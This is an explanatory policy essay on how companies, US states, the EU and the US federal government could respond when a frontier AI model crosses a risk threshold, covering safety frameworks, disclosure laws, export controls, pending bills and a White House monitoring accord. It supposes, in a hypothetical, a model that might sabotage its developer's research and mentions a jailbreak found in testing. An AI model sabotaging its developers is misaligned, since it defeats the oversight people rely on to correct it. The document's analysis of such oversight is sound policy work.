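If a model reaches a threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google DeepMind mainly aims to share information with the appropriate authorities. This may include the model's characteristics, the test results and the company's plans for reducing the risk. But the company aims to share it only where that would help make frontier AI safer, and it sets no deadline. It could also keep developing the model after sending the information.

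Several frameworks have included a promise to ask for regulation. METR's original proposal and Anthropic's 2025 footnote about careless competitors both required a company that lowered its safeguards to press for rules covering everyone. These promises cover regulation but not practical help from governments, such as a secure data centre.

Anthropic comes closest to giving up the decision. In its 2026 policy, it says its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed every relevant frontier developer. They would decide which companies had to argue that their systems were safe, and whether those arguments were good enough. Anthropic also wants countries to agree on standards of evidence, so that they don't compete by demanding less evidence. It suggests that, until then, auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments voluntarily.

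This is a recommendation, though, and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision about its own models. None of these clauses commits a company to wait for a government's answer.

### What the law allows today

The three US state laws on frontier AI mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the Illinois law will also require annual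 independent audits from 2028.

None of these laws creates a regulator that can order a company to stop training or withhold a model. California's law has some indirect force, because a company that publishes a firm promise to halt and then breaks it can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But if a halt costs $1 billion a month, as in the earlier example, that fine equals the cost of about 43 minutes of halting. The law also gives companies a reason to keep firm promises out of the framework they designate under it.

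The European Union's AI Act is stronger. Its requirements for the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can evaluate a model, request measures to reduce its risks, and restrict or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which equals the cost of six weeks of the halt in the example.

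The EU AI Act mostly exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has no clear way to stop a training run in California. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send the Commission a report on a model's risks.

The US federal government has no law written for this purpose. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a process for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but developers take part voluntarily (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Ten days later, the administration used a much older power.

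### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own employees, could have access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the licence requirement the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

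The department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence, without first consulting the public. Just Security notes that it has often done this for semiconductor exports to China. Applying the same power to a chatbot is much more doubtful, because somebody who uses Fable over the internet receives an answer, not the weights, and officials have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the order's legal backing is "novel and uncertain". It considers the president's emergency sanctions powers an even weaker basis, partly because Congress has exempted "informational materials" from them.

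The legal case for export controls is strongest for the weights, because giving them to a foreign employee probably counts as an export. But Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights could lock out some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problem. The control would not stop the company's American staff from training the next model.

Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day, O'Brien reports, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did this at the government's request, without an order.

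| Law or power | In effect | Can it stop a release? | Can it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | No, it requires disclosure and compliance with the company's own framework | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No, it requires disclosure | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | No, it requires disclosure and audits | No |
| EU AI Act | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Yes, within the EU | Not clearly |
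| EU code of practice | Voluntary since 2025 | Only through the signatory's own commitment | Only through the signatory's own commitment |
| US vetting before release | June 2026 | No, it is voluntary | No |
| US export controls | Used against Anthropic in June 2026 | In practice, though the legal basis is doubtful | No, but they can keep foreign staff from the weights |

### A notice under current law

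Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a developer in San Francisco, three months ahead of a competitor, finds that an unreleased model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The developer needs good evidence that the model will not sabotage its work, and nobody knows how to get it. The developer stops training and writes to the federal government, the three states and the European Commission to ask what to do.

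1. **The states read the notice.** Crossing a threshold is not in itself a safety incident, so the 15-day and 72-hour deadlines probably don't apply unless the model has also done something dangerous. California would have learned of the problem eventually, because large developers regularly send its emergency services office summaries of the risks from internal use. State officials can ask questions, but these laws don't let them order the developer to stay stopped.
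2. **The Commission asks for evidence.** It can warn the developer that it would restrict the model in Europe. The developer has no plans to release the model, so the warning changes little.
3. **Federal officials offer to test the model.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, can examine it if the developer agrees. The tests confirm that the model is very capable, but they don't supply the missing evidence of alignment.
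4. **The Commerce Department considers a letter.** It could require a licence before any foreign national gets access to the weights. This would exclude some of the developer's safety researchers and leave its other staff free to resume training.
5. **The competitor reaches the threshold in May.** It has not written to anyone. If its framework contains no halt provision, it can continue without breaking California's law.
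6. **The developer decides for itself.** No official has forbidden it to resume or told it that resuming would be safe. It has the same evidence as in February and has lost its lead.

The notice might still help, since Congress could hold hearings on it and the White House could ask both companies to wait. Judging by OpenAI's response in June, an informal request may be the federal government's most effective tool at present. But a company can refuse. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, says Anthropic did so in June, when officials asked it to fix a weakness in Fable or withdraw the model.

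### What the pending bills would add

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Power over release | Power over training | Status |
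|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Government may block a dangerous model | No direct limit on pace | House proposal from a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developer needs approval first | No direct limit on pace | Senate proposal from a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; Commerce Secretary may block | CAISI may limit the growth of capabilities or of the resources that go into development | House discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |

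The SAFE AI Act would change the hypothetical case most. Almost as soon as the bill became law, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order to halt, and could apply it to the competitor as well. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research.

Most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029. Several companies could cross the same threshold in the meantime.

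None of the three bills is close to becoming law. In July, Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would have replaced differing state rules with national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He has not formally backed the revised version. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached a full House vote by mid-September. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

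### What Anthropic has asked for

Amodei wants legislation to cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the overall pace. Under Amodei's November outline, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each generation took 120 days to build, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 210 days and slow progress by about 43 percent. But because the wait has a fixed length, it would end whether or not researchers had found a missing safeguard.

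Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, strongly agrees with both.

Anthropic had circulated a much weaker proposal only weeks earlier. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes a draft that leaked in October. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have given no special weight to the views of the department or the outside evaluators. The court would have considered the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not direct it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York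 and Illinois. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the company would revise the language on state laws.

Anthropic is also preparing a policy on the pace of AI development, separate from its rules for individual models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company will publish the framework by 15 January 2027 or explain why it has not. By 15 December, it aims to propose how governments could support evaluators inside companies, including who would pay them. The framework is due in the same month that Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model.

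### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and independent directors oversee the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

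The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord allows for later legislation but doesn't guarantee any.

In early December, an administration task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, agreed with the companies that each would set up its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing the deadline. Standards for the controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

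Outside auditors could make it harder for a developer to avoid a decision on whether its model has crossed a threshold. But an auditor who checks whether controls work can only report that a safeguard is missing, and the accord, as Mascellino describes it, doesn't require the developer to stop after such a report.

### What governments can supply

A government can help most with safeguards that are possible but beyond one company. It has experience dealing with hostile intelligence services, can vet staff, and could pay for the kind of secure data centres that the Institute for Progress proposed. Putting these safeguards in place would still take years. A developer that asked in February for protection against the most capable states would not have it by May, so governments would need to start building before a developer asks.

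Governments can also set rules that bind a developer's rivals. In the earlier example of ten developers, one developer's withdrawal reduced the yearly risk of catastrophe only from 9.6 to 8.6 percent. A government that stopped six of them would reduce it to 3.9 percent. It could also require developers to halt together, without the antitrust problem that companies face when they agree to do so privately.

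The remaining four developers might be abroad, and only governments can negotiate treaties. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would be much less than an agreement to stop training, but it would let officials discuss a danger to both countries if a developer discovered one.

Governments may also make a safeguard less necessary. For example, the White House launched a clearing house with companies in July to deal with software vulnerabilities, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). If defenders repair enough flaws, a model that is good at hacking can do less damage. Better detection of new diseases would similarly limit the damage from biological weapons. It is much harder to think of an equivalent for a model that might sabotage its developer.

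### What governments lack

The June order shows how badly a government can decide without a standard. A tester, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak for Fable. Sacks said the jailbreak could help someone get a cyberweapon working. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Rozenshtein could not tell from the public evidence who was right. Agreement on the facts would not have settled the matter, because no rule specified how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government could withdraw a model. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes Hashim's observation that the order followed no formal testing process or agreed thresholds.

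Staffing is another difficulty. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would rely on independent organisations for testing, whereas the SAFE AI Act would need government evaluators who could work inside every frontier developer and understand what they saw. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the most demanding outside test of Astra's hacking ability, has shown that a government can employ such people. But measuring whether a model can break into a network is easier than judging whether a safety case for automated research is convincing, which the companies' own experts still disagree about.

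### Objections

Companies might end up controlling the regulator. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The worry is reasonable because, under Anthropic's leaked draft, evaluators could have certified themselves, and one legal expert whom Hashim quotes expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits. This is a reason to license the evaluators and keep companies from choosing lenient ones, but a poor reason to keep the current arrangement, in which a developer judges its own safeguards.

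A government might also use its power against companies it dislikes. The Pentagon had already tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" before the June order, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's behaviour. A developer that expects such treatment has another reason not to report a dangerous model.

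Amodei had asked for safeguards against political favouritism a few days before the letter arrived. The best protection is probably a published standard that applies to every developer, with written reasons for each decision and a quick appeal. Anthropic's draft relied too heavily on the courts, because a dangerous model could stay on sale during litigation. An order could instead take effect immediately but lapse after 30 days unless a judge extended it.

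Political pressure can also make a government too lenient. Basu summarises the terms of the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An administration that wants its country to lead in AI may not want to hear that the leading company should stop. Its intelligence agencies may want to use the dangerous model themselves. Congress could reduce this problem by giving the decision to officials with fixed terms and separating the people who assess a model from those who might use it, but no law can make a government cautious if voters and politicians don't want it to be.

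Finally, foreign developers would keep working during a delay. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has enough of a lead to afford reasonable precautions, and supports three bills that would restrict China's access to chips. This is a good reply to someone who opposes a delay of a few months, but a delay of several years would outlast the lead even if tighter chip controls extended it somewhat.

### If the regulator cannot get the safeguard either

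If nobody can build the safeguard, a regulator has to choose between banning the model and tolerating the risk. Suppose its experts think the model has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year without the safeguard, and expect the research needed to build the safeguard to take five years. Allowing the model would mean accepting a risk of about 14 percent over that time, while banning it would mean doing without its benefits for at least five years, and perhaps permanently.

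A regulator can sometimes choose a middle option, such as allowing only vetted customers to use the model, as the US government did with Mythos 5. If this reduced the yearly risk to 1 percent, the risk over five years would be about 5 percent. Limiting customers would do little, though, if the main danger came from what the model did inside the company.

A government has a better claim than a company to make this choice on the public's behalf, because voters can remove it and it doesn't depend on the model for its revenue. But it has no better evidence about whether the model is safe, so the outcome depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing a model, so a model whose safety nobody could demonstrate should stay off the market. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the developer could release the same model unless the government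 acted to block it. Anthropic's leaked draft would have been more permissive still, because the government would have had to convince a court that the model was dangerous.
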